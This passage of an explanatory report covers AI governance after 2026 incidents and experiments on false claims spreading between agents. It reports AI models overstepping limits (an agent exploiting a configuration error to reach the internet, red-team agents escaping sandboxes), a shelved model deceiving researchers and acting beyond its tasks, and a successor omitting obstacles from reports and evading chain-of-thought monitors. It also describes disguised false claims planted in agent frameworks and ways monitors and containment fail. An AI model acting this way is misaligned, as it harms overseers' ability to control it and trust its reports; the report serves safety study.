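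These powers suit cases where a developer has neglected its tests for months. They would not help with the lemonade warning, which reaches thousands of shops before regulators in Brussels could open a case. Against a cascade that fast, a law has to rely on what companies build into their systems beforehand. Articles 14 and 15 require this most directly, but they are among the deferred duties. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready.

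### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI also has voluntary rules, called the Preparedness Framework. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explains how OpenAI's practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a Californian law. According to this document, the voluntary rules can go beyond what the law requires and do not depend on a legal computing threshold.

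OpenAI's voluntary rules resemble the confined version of the precautionary principle. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, also needs them during development. Prioritizing measurable risks is the framework's weak point, because precaution matters most for dangers that nobody can measure yet.

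In August 2026 OpenAI had two reasons to slow down: the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The pause covered only OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The company had already stopped the research model behind most of the July attack.

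According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

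The new monitoring is still slow compared with the agents. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern, and its rule for serious alerts gives staff another 30 minutes before they must pause. Even if OpenAI met both deadlines, agents could exchange about 400 messages in that time at the pace of the main message board's first hours in July.

### The September pause and offline training

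On 20 September, one of OpenAI's advanced models exploited a configuration error during training and gained access to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agent reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

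In August, OpenAI announced controls designed to prevent a single compromise from giving an agent internet access. A month later, a single configuration error gave an agent that access. The first pause had not fixed the problem, perhaps because the new controls did not yet cover that environment or because they did not work as designed.

OpenAI used the second pause to attack its own defences. After July it had kept a few connections for measurement, logging and authentication, and its teams of red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services, as Business Standard reports. The agents also escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. The best argument for the pause is that it gave OpenAI time to find and repair faults it had not known about, since only postponing the same training run would not reduce the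 risk.

OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes. There is also some reason to doubt the monitors, because METR and Redwood Research disclosed on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

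Since the restart, OpenAI has trained its frontier models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. Agents may communicate only with authorisation, and the monitoring system checks for unapproved collaboration, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but would not by itself stop one agent from misleading another inside the same system. The communication restrictions put barriers between agents.

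The restriction may be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued before the change that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would practically require moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI's system of stored pages seems to avoid some of the difficulty, though OpenAI has not disconnected its researchers in the way Adler described.

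OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not describe those safeguards. The Five Eyes guidance has the same weakness. Without a stated test, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has lifted a restriction because the danger has fallen or because the restriction has become inconvenient.

### The model OpenAI shelved

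In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

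The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

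These results compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether it is safer than the shelved one. Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding GPT-6.1 back. Thezvi considers similar scores a sign of decline, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. That may be too pessimistic, but any score can be harder to trust when the model knows it is being tested.

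OpenAI has since moved closer to the strong form of precaution. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

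Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to proceed, but they belong to the same organisation as the people who assess safety.

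### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic had made a much firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

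Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It added that tests of dangerous capabilities had often given ambiguous results, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company could not meet some of the policy's higher requirements. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and safety plans.

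This is Sunstein's objection applied to competition between companies. If a pause could itself lead to catastrophe, Anthropic can no longer decide what to do by limiting precaution to catastrophic harm. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how long the pause lasts and whether rivals would continue. OpenAI paused for two weeks and then for 11 days, and still launched new flagship models in September and November. Short pauses therefore seem manageable, although Anthropic's old pledge could have required a much longer one.

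A company can show restraint without a pledge. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction. However, Anthropic gave up an advance commitment that others could hold it to. Such commitments are easier to keep if competitors make them too. In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that coalitions usually address AI risks better than individual companies do.

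### A cap on autonomy

Other researchers would restrict what developers build, even if developers test it well. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as people give agents more control.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale of autonomy has five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which step to take, which tool to use, and whether to continue. At the top, it can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues see potential benefits in the intermediate levels but think the top one carries too much risk. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different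 warning systems.

Deciding what counts as a limit is difficult. Coding agents routinely write and run new programs, and a sandbox limits them only as long as they cannot get out of it. OpenAI thought it had confined its agents in July. A cap on autonomy that ruled out coding agents altogether would probably have prevented the attack, but it would also have ruled out many products people now use.

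The cap would do little to stop the lemonade warning from spreading. The shops' agents only read messages, cancel orders and pass on alerts, so they are well below the top level. A cascade depends on how agents are connected, and thousands of fairly simple agents can be connected in a way that lets one spread.

Keeping people in control at each shop might help more. If every cancellation needed a manager's approval, each manager would have only one request to review, so none would be overwhelmed. The warning would also spread only as fast as managers answered their messages. But they would all see the same false warning, apparently from the bottler, and most might reasonably approve the cancellation. The delay would help only if someone phoned the bottler in the meantime and the correction spread faster than the warning.

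### Resilience as an alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach. They argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that policymakers should prefer resilience (a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) to restriction. They think policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands create single points of failure, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify drastic restrictions.

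They support acting before harm occurs, through incident reporting, stronger cyber defences, and established engineering controls such as least privilege and fail-safes. They also want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty. Many of these measures would be worth having whether or not advanced AI proves dangerous, so Sunstein's objection has less force against them.

For the lemonade warning, resilience would mean shops hold a few days' stock, can reverse a cancellation until the evening, and have a second supplier. Most shops would then lose very little, even if nobody stopped the warning in the first hour. Resilience works less well when the harm is immediate and irreversible. If the agents had sent money to strangers instead of cancelling orders, the shops would have needed a barrier that acted before payment. Stock exchanges use automatic trading halts for a similar reason.

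Bengio and colleagues take a middle position. In July 2026 they added societal resilience as the fourth pillar of their research agenda because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough, while keeping risk assessment, development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. But they found that practices for managing several agents together are less mature than those for single agents. Resilience between agents therefore still depends partly on further research, so firms can't simply buy it.

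### The White House accord

The US administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

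The case for this approach is that companies can adopt new controls faster than legislators can write them, without giving up the benefits of AI in the meantime. OpenAI's changes after July support the claim about speed. It rebuilt much of its monitoring in weeks, whereas the EU has postponed some of its duties for AI systems until 2028. But a company can also abandon a voluntary control quickly, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

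Mohanty also recommends voluntary commitments for agents, but wants them independently verified and certified, and includes major deployers as well as AI laboratories. The accord's external auditors could do some of the verification. In the lemonade example, an auditor might check whether a developer trains its model to confirm an alarming message before acting on it. But the accord's signatories are companies that make models or chips. They don't include the bottler and the shops, which decide which agents may send each other warnings.

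## Experiments on errors spreading between agents

A firm that decides which of its agents may message each other needs to know when a false statement will stop spreading and when it will reach all of them. Incidents rarely show this, because nobody can rerun them with a link cut or a safeguard added, but researchers can do both in experiments. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modelled how one false claim moves through a group of agents. They then planted such claims in six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems and designed a check on messages to stop the claims from spreading.

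### How a false claim passes from agent to agent

Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim when its output states the claim or depends on it. For example, the drinks wholesaler's ordering agent adopts the claim that 40 bottles are in stock when it orders 440 more, even if the order doesn't mention the 40. An agent that repeats a claim only to reject it has not adopted it. In their model, a false consensus occurs when the share of agents adopting the claim rises above a chosen level and stays there for several rounds.

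The model uses four symbols:

- **s** is the probability that an agent has adopted the claim in a given round. Each agent has its own s, and the average over all agents is the claim's coverage.
- **β** (beta) is the chance that a link passes the claim on in one round, from an agent that has adopted it to one that reads its output.
- **δ** (delta) is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent drops the claim from one round to the next, whether by checking it, correcting itself or losing track of it.
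- **A** is the map of links, a grid with a row and a column for each agent. It has a 1 where the row's agent reads the column's agent, and a 0 elsewhere.

From one round to the next, each agent's probability changes as follows:

new s = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × c

The first part is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it had not adopted the claim but now does. Here c is the chance that at least one of the agents it reads passes the claim on. If it reads two agents, with probabilities s₁ and s₂, then

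c = 1 − (1 − β × s₁) × (1 − β × s₂).

This multiplication assumes that the two links succeed or fail independently, just as the earlier arithmetic for safeguards did.

### The condition for growth

While the claim is rare, every s is close to zero. That makes 1 − s almost 1, and c almost equal to β times the sum of s over the agents being read, because the product of two small numbers is negligible. The equation simplifies to

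new s ≈ (1 − δ) × s + β × (sum of s over the agents it reads).

The map A does this adding up for all the agents at once. For certain patterns of adoption, the result is the same pattern multiplied by a number, called an eigenvalue of A. The largest eigenvalue in magnitude is ρ(A), and it belongs to the pattern that grows fastest. Each round multiplies that pattern by

(1 − δ) + β × ρ(A),

so the claim spreads if this factor is greater than 1, which is the same as

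β × ρ(A) > δ.

Suppose five agents all read one another, and each has a 1% chance of having adopted the claim. Each agent reads four others, whose chances add up to 4%. The map therefore multiplies the pattern by four, so ρ(A) = 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for this layout, which gives βρ(A) = 0.37 × 4 = 1.48.

Since δ is a probability, it can't exceed 1. Even at δ = 1, where every agent drops the claim after a single round, the chance of adoption would still rise from 1% to about 1.48% in the next round. In the model, better recovery alone therefore can't prevent growth in this group. The firm would have to lower β by checking messages, or lower ρ(A) by cutting links.

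The table gives the estimates for all four layouts that Xie and colleagues tested. The values of ρ(A) follow from the layouts themselves.

| Links among five agents | β | δ | ρ(A) | β × ρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub exchanging messages with four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| A one-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| A chain with some links back, added at random | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |
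| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

### Why the condition misses one-way chains

The condition is misleading for the one-way chain. With ρ(A) = 0, it becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false, so the error should not grow, but the error reached 92% of the agents. Xie and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy.

The explanation is that ρ(A) describes growth that can continue indefinitely, and that requires a loop. In a one-way chain, an error can never return to an agent it has left, so growth has to stop at the last agent. It can still pass through every agent on the way. If each link gets only one try and β is 0.92, an error made by the first of five agents reaches the fifth with probability

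0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72.

At a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, the error would take far longer to fade than a five-step job lasts. The shortcut fails for the chain, but the full equation works well.

This matters because many business processes are one-way chains. The wholesaler's stock agent informs the ordering agent, which informs the payment agent, and no information flows back. The condition would class that system as safe, although one misread delivery note led the firm to buy 440 bottles it didn't need. For a chain, multiplying the chances that each link passes on an error is more useful than calculating ρ(A).

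### What the fitted values measure

To produce the estimates in the table, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random, harmless codeword and recorded which agents later repeated it. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each layout. A codeword is easy to trace, but it is neither true nor false, so agents have no reason to correct it. The near-zero recovery rates are therefore unsurprising, and they provide little evidence about how often agents would correct a false stock figure.

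The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Xie and colleagues could adjust two numbers to match only four points on each layout's curve. When they fitted the same equation to real attacks, the predicted coverage was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

Another problem is that β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across layouts. It should be about the same in every layout if β described how easily an agent picks up a claim and A described the layout. β is lowest where every agent reads four others, perhaps because four copies of the same message don't give an agent four independent chances to pick up the claim. A firm therefore can't keep β fixed and calculate what would happen if it cut half the links. The model is useful for explaining why links matter, but it can't yet be used to decide how many to allow.

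### False claims in six frameworks

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues placed an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. They ran the experiment in six frameworks, each with three or four agents. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. Some agents were assigned to check the others' work, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

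How far a false notice spread depended heavily on which agent received it first. In two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a central manager passes messages between workers. A false notice given to the manager reached every agent, but one given to a worker reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. A firm that can closely check only one agent's messages therefore has good reason to choose the manager.

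Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time, because a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work and a correction at the sixth came after almost four. This result is nearly true by definition, since contaminated work has more time to build up before a later correction. It doesn't show that agents resist a late correction more strongly, though the AI Village agents' four-day search for an imaginary contact list suggests that they can.

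The most informative results come from tests in which agents received false claims as ordinary messages. The agents worked on data analysis, mathematics, and science questions whose answers they had to look up, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and type of message. A false claim seldom reached the final output when the message just stated it. The main exception was MetaGPT, where it did in 47% of runs on the mathematics tasks.

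Xie and colleagues then disguised the claims, using phrases such as "per company policy" in some messages and presenting the claim as an urgent security fix in others. In five of the six frameworks, the disguised claims reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs. In CrewAI, the figure was 32% to 52%.

The links were the same, so the wording of the message must explain the difference. The chance that a link passes on a claim depends on the claim as well as the agents, and a system that filters out plain mistakes may do almost nothing to stop one that seems authoritative. An honest mistake can seem authoritative too, as when the wholesaler's stock agent writes "confirmed by stocktake" beside the 40 bottles, which would give the ordering agent less reason to question the number.

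### A check on every message

The safeguard that Xie and colleagues designed is a barrier between agents that leaves the links alone and inspects what passes along them. It works in five steps:

1. **Split the message.** The software breaks each message into separate claims, such as "40 bottles are in stock" and "the target is 480".
2. **Compare each claim with a record.** The record holds claims that the system has already confirmed, with their sources. A claim that follows from them is green, one that contradicts them is red, and anything else is yellow.
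3. **Decide which yellow claims to verify.** The fast mode verifies none and attaches a warning to them. The balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as a manager. The strict mode verifies them all.
4. **Verify.** The software looks for outside evidence, and a language model judges whether the claim is true, false or still uncertain. Claims judged true join the record.
5. **Release or return the message.** If any claim is red, the message goes back to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the software removes the claims that are still red and sends the rest.

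Suppose the wholesaler's record contains last week's count of 520 bottles and this week's sales of 40. The claim that 40 are left should be labeled red if the screening model can do the subtraction. If the record contains neither number, the claim is yellow. The fast mode would then pass it on with a warning, and the ordering agent might well order the bottles anyway.

Xie and colleagues tested this safeguard in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They do not name the language model that ran the agents. They report that the safeguard kept the false claim out of the final output in at least 89% of runs. This headline figure is the average for the fast mode, which did worst overall.

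The average includes runs with undisguised claims, most of which would have died out anyway, so the table also gives averages for disguised claims alone, calculated from the published results for each combination.

| Safeguard | Prevented, all runs | Prevented, disguised claims | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 2% | 41 | 7,365 |
| Senders review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 101 | 13,212 |
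| Message check, fast | 89% | 86% | 150 | 20,789 |
| Message check, balanced | 93% | 90% | 179 | 30,947 |
| Message check, strict | 94% | 93% | 215 | 56,314 |

The message check still works well when the easy cases are excluded. Self-review, in which an agent looks over its own message, works poorly on the remaining cases because almost all of its successes were against claims that posed little danger. It is easy to add and takes few resources, but here it was nearly useless against a claim that the agent had already accepted.

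However, the strict mode took about five times as long as running with no safeguard and used more than seven times as many tokens. A firm might accept that for payments, but not for every message about stock.

Some individual results were also poor compared with the averages. In LangGraph, on data analysis with a false claim disguised as policy, the fast mode prevented infection in only 8 of 40 runs. On science questions with a claim disguised as a security fix, the strict mode prevented infection in 18 of 40 runs and the fast mode in 33, so more verification apparently made the results worse. One possible reason is that the verifier sometimes accepted the false claim, which then entered the record as a trusted fact, whereas an unverified claim would have kept its warning.

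Xie and colleagues also tested two rival safeguards. One replaces any message it classifies as unsafe with a placeholder, and the other restricts which agent may hand work to which. On average, the first kept the false claim out of the final output in 79% of runs and the second in 76%. But only 11% and 16% of runs, respectively, ended with a completed task and no false claim, compared with 88% to 93% for the three modes of the message check. A safeguard can stop errors from spreading by stopping the work, so a test needs to count finished tasks as well as contained errors.

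### What happened when they removed a component

Xie and colleagues also switched off one part of the strict mode at a time. The safeguard prevented infection in 40% of runs without the step that splits messages into claims, and in 14% without detection. When the software identified false claims but did not block them, it prevented infection in 3% of runs, almost the same as with no safeguard.

The parts in this test are stages of one safeguard rather than separate layers. The blocking stage can only block what the detection stage finds, whereas separate layers should still work when one of them fails. A large drop after removing one part therefore shows that the part is necessary and is a single point of failure.

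The result about blocking is still useful because many companies buy monitoring first and decide later how to respond to alerts. OpenAI had the same problem in June, when staff investigated an alarm about its agents and let the test continue.

The message check is less certain to hold up in longer jobs. In AutoGen, where four agents share one conversation, the strict mode cut the estimated β from 0.26 to 0.05, and final coverage fell from 76% to 8%. But the estimated recovery rate also fell, from 0.10 to zero. With ρ(A) = 3, the condition for growth becomes 0.15 > 0, which is still met. Taken literally, the model predicts that a rare false claim would keep growing by 15% per round, doubling about every five rounds. The recovery estimate may be zero only because few agents adopted the claim, leaving few to recover. In the experiment, the check slowed the spread enough for short jobs, but a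 firm whose agents run for days would need a longer test.

### Experiments in which errors shrank

Passing work from agent to agent can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers planted no errors, so the only mistakes were the models' own.

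Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into claims and gave the answer an error score between 0 and 1. The score combines a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected the claim in 35% of cases, made it less wrong in 19%, left the error unchanged in 21%, and made it worse in 7%. They deleted the claim in 11% of cases, and in about 4% they damaged or removed a claim that had been true. The remaining claims changed in other ways. Deleting a claim lowers the error score without making anybody better informed, which may be why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains.

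Much of the improvement may come from using a better model at the end. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second, and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA had the lowest error score of the three, so the score would probably have fallen even if later agents had ignored the earlier answers.

A further test changed the order of the models, which helps to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 on average when it went first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it went last. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to have reduced its errors by 0.08 or 0.09, a little over half of the 0.15 fall in the original three-agent chains. Accuracy in those two orders was 0.789 and 0.791, no lower than at the start of the original chains, so the small loss of accuracy may be due more to LLaMA than to chain length.

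The error score is somewhat unreliable. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed the step that splits answers into claims, the score rose from 0.272 to 0.338. That step is part of the scoring and does not help the agents, so the increase shows how much the score depends on how answers are scored. They also report two different scores, 0.333 and 0.352, for the same comparison method, in which a model consults retrieved documents. Differences of a few hundredths should therefore be given little weight.

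By contrast, later agents corrected few earlier errors in Barrak's pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic. A plausible reason for the difference is the information available to the later agents. A model trained on thousands of pages about photosynthesis can spot a mistake about chloroplasts, but training can't supply the ordering agent with the number of bottles in a particular warehouse.

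The agents' instructions probably matter too. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the whole question again, so each could reconsider the answer. In most business systems, each agent has its own part of the job and treats the previous agent's output as a starting point. So the chains in *Hallucination Cascade* are a better guide to using a second agent as an editor than to dividing work among specialists.

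Jamshidi and colleagues also describe plans to test chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, but report no results from them. The tests with planted errors would be especially useful, because planting the same errors in the same frameworks as Xie and colleagues would allow a direct comparison. For now, the two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because in both, plain mistakes often disappeared as agents passed work along, and errors spread severely when a claim came from a trusted source or appeared to.

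### What a test of layers needs

To show that several safeguards reduce cascades, an experiment should run the same agents on the same tasks with no safeguard, with each safeguard alone, and with the safeguards together. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the second safeguard added anything to the first. The experiment should also count how many agents a fault reaches, since a monitor can raise an alarm about every fault without stopping any from spreading. It should use realistic faults, ideally from systems already in use, because people who design both the safeguards and the test may choose faults that their safeguards happen to catch.

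Two studies have tested larger packages of controls. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), work done mainly at the bank Barclays, combined six controls. The package gives each agent a risk score, logs its plans, actions and messages, and adjusts its permissions while it works. It also enforces rules about the order of events, looks for unusual behaviour, and contains any agent that causes concern.

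One of its rules, for example, requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of an agent starting it. If nobody does, the system can record a violation and escalate it, but the money may already have gone unless something holds the transfer in the meantime.

MI9 has four levels of containment. The mildest adds monitoring and human checkpoints. The next lets the agent finish its current task but not start new plans, and the third takes away some of its tools. The strictest moves the agent into a simulated environment, where its actions seem to succeed but affect nothing outside. Wang and colleagues chose gradual steps because a sudden shutdown can itself set off a cascade. If the wholesaler stopped its payment agent without warning, suppliers would go unpaid and might hold back deliveries.

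Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 artificial scenarios. One Gemini model wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and a larger one generated the logs for the safeguards. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. One combination of existing monitoring software detected 94.0% and blocked 11.6%, and another detected 68.5% and blocked 2.0%.

The gap between detection and blocking is the most useful part of these results. A company that looked only at the 99.8% detection rate would think it was almost fully protected, even though more than four in ten attempts went ahead. The comparison with existing software is harder to interpret because MI9 had access to the agents' plans and messages, while the other software mostly recorded technical events such as tool calls. MI9's advantage may come from this better information rather than from combining six controls.

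Wang and colleagues included failures of coordination between agents among their scenarios, but they did not measure how many agents a fault reached. They acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live systems and against agents that try to defeat it.

Joshi and Shukla's *Governance- and Security-by-Design* reports 800 experiments, mostly on computer code written by GPT-4, so they provide only narrow evidence about agents. Half of the experiments asked the model to revise code repeatedly, and half gave it increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Without safeguards, security flaws rose by 37.6% after five revisions, and the model's use of security knowledge fell by 47% with 40,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

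With a set of monitoring agents in place, flaws rose by 4.2% over ten revisions and the loss of security knowledge fell to 18%, both substantial improvements. But the experiments track errors that accumulate as one model repeatedly revises its own work, so they don't directly test how agents mislead one another. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, by contrast, rewriting reduced errors. Each revision of a program may add features, which can introduce new flaws, whereas rewriting a short factual answer lets an agent leave out doubtful claims.

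Joshi and Shukla also claim that three real deployments, in medical diagnosis, financial risk and legal documents, had an average of 40% fewer safety incidents than with conventional external monitoring. This would be the most relevant result in any of these studies if the details supported it, but Joshi and Shukla don't give the number of incidents or describe the systems used for comparison. A 40% reduction could be a fall from five incidents to three, which could easily be chance. The longest deployment lasted six months, which leaves little time to observe rare failures.

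| Study | One safeguard compared with several | What it measured | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | No. They compared alternatives and removed stages from one of them | Spread between agents | Existing frameworks with planted claims |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | No. They varied the number and order of agents | Errors along chains of two or three | General-knowledge questions |
| Wang and colleagues | No. They tested six controls as a package | Detection and blocking | Scenarios written by a language model |
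| Joshi and Shukla | No. They tested a set of monitoring agents as a package | Flaws in code, and incidents | Generated code and three deployments |

### The missing comparison

Xie and colleagues' set-up would need only a small change to test layers properly. Suppose a false claim spreads in 80% of runs with no safeguard, in 20% with a message check alone, and in 40% with only a rule that a person must confirm any large order. The message check lets through a quarter of the faults that would otherwise spread, and the person lets through half. If they work independently, together they should leave

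80% × 1/4 × 1/2 = 10%.

If the two together also leave 20%, the person adds nothing to the message check, even if the rule worked well alone. This could happen if both rely on the same stock record, because a person looking at the wrong number would approve the same order.

The experiment should also run the same agents with no links between them, to show how many make the mistake on their own. The Hugging Face investigation did not include this comparison.

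Such an experiment would also need more runs than the 40 per combination that Xie and colleagues used to test safeguards. With 40 runs, failure rates of 10% and 20% would mean four and eight failures, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 400 runs, they would mean 40 and 80 failures, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

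## Studies of whether safeguards fail together

Until someone runs that comparison, the best evidence about layered safeguards comes from studies that measure how often several models, reviewers or defences make the same mistake. A small overlap in their mistakes can remove most of the benefit of combining them.

### The cost of a shared weakness

Suppose the wholesaler again puts a permission check, a monitor and a human approver in front of its payment agent, and each misses 10% of bad actions. This time, 5% of bad actions defeat all three through a common weakness. For example, all three may rely on a supplier record that a fraudster has changed. Out of 10,000 bad actions:

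1. The common weakness lets 500 past every safeguard.
2. Each safeguard misses 1,000 in total, so it also misses 500 of the other 9,500. That is 1 in 19, or about 5.3%.
3. If those other misses are independent, 9,500 × (1/19)³ ≈ 1.4 of them get past all three.
4. The total is about 501, or 5.0%.

If the safeguards were fully independent, they would have missed only 10, or 0.1%. The stack missed about fifty times as many. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still catches 90%.

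| Number of safeguards | Missed if all are independent | Missed with the common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

Barriers between agents can also fail together. If the check on each link lets through a quarter of false claims and the checks err independently, a false claim crosses four links with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. If all four checks run on one model, a claim that gets past the first may get past the rest, and the probability could be as high as 25%.

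### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so chance agreement would be 33%. In another set, answered by 349 models and usually with ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

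The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose an agent and its monitor each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they always err on the same questions, both are wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 6%. The 60% is consistent with either case, so it can't be used as a miss rate in the calculation above. It still matters for monitoring, because a monitor that reaches a different wrong answer disagrees with the agent and may raise an alarm.

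*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) counted joint errors more directly and found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If each model had missed half the questions at random, the chance of all 37 missing a particular one would be less than one in 100 billion. Some of the 160 may have faulty answer keys, but a vote among these models could not correct the errors on the rest.

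More accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies, as Kim and colleagues found. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for chance agreement. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. The basic correction is

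similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

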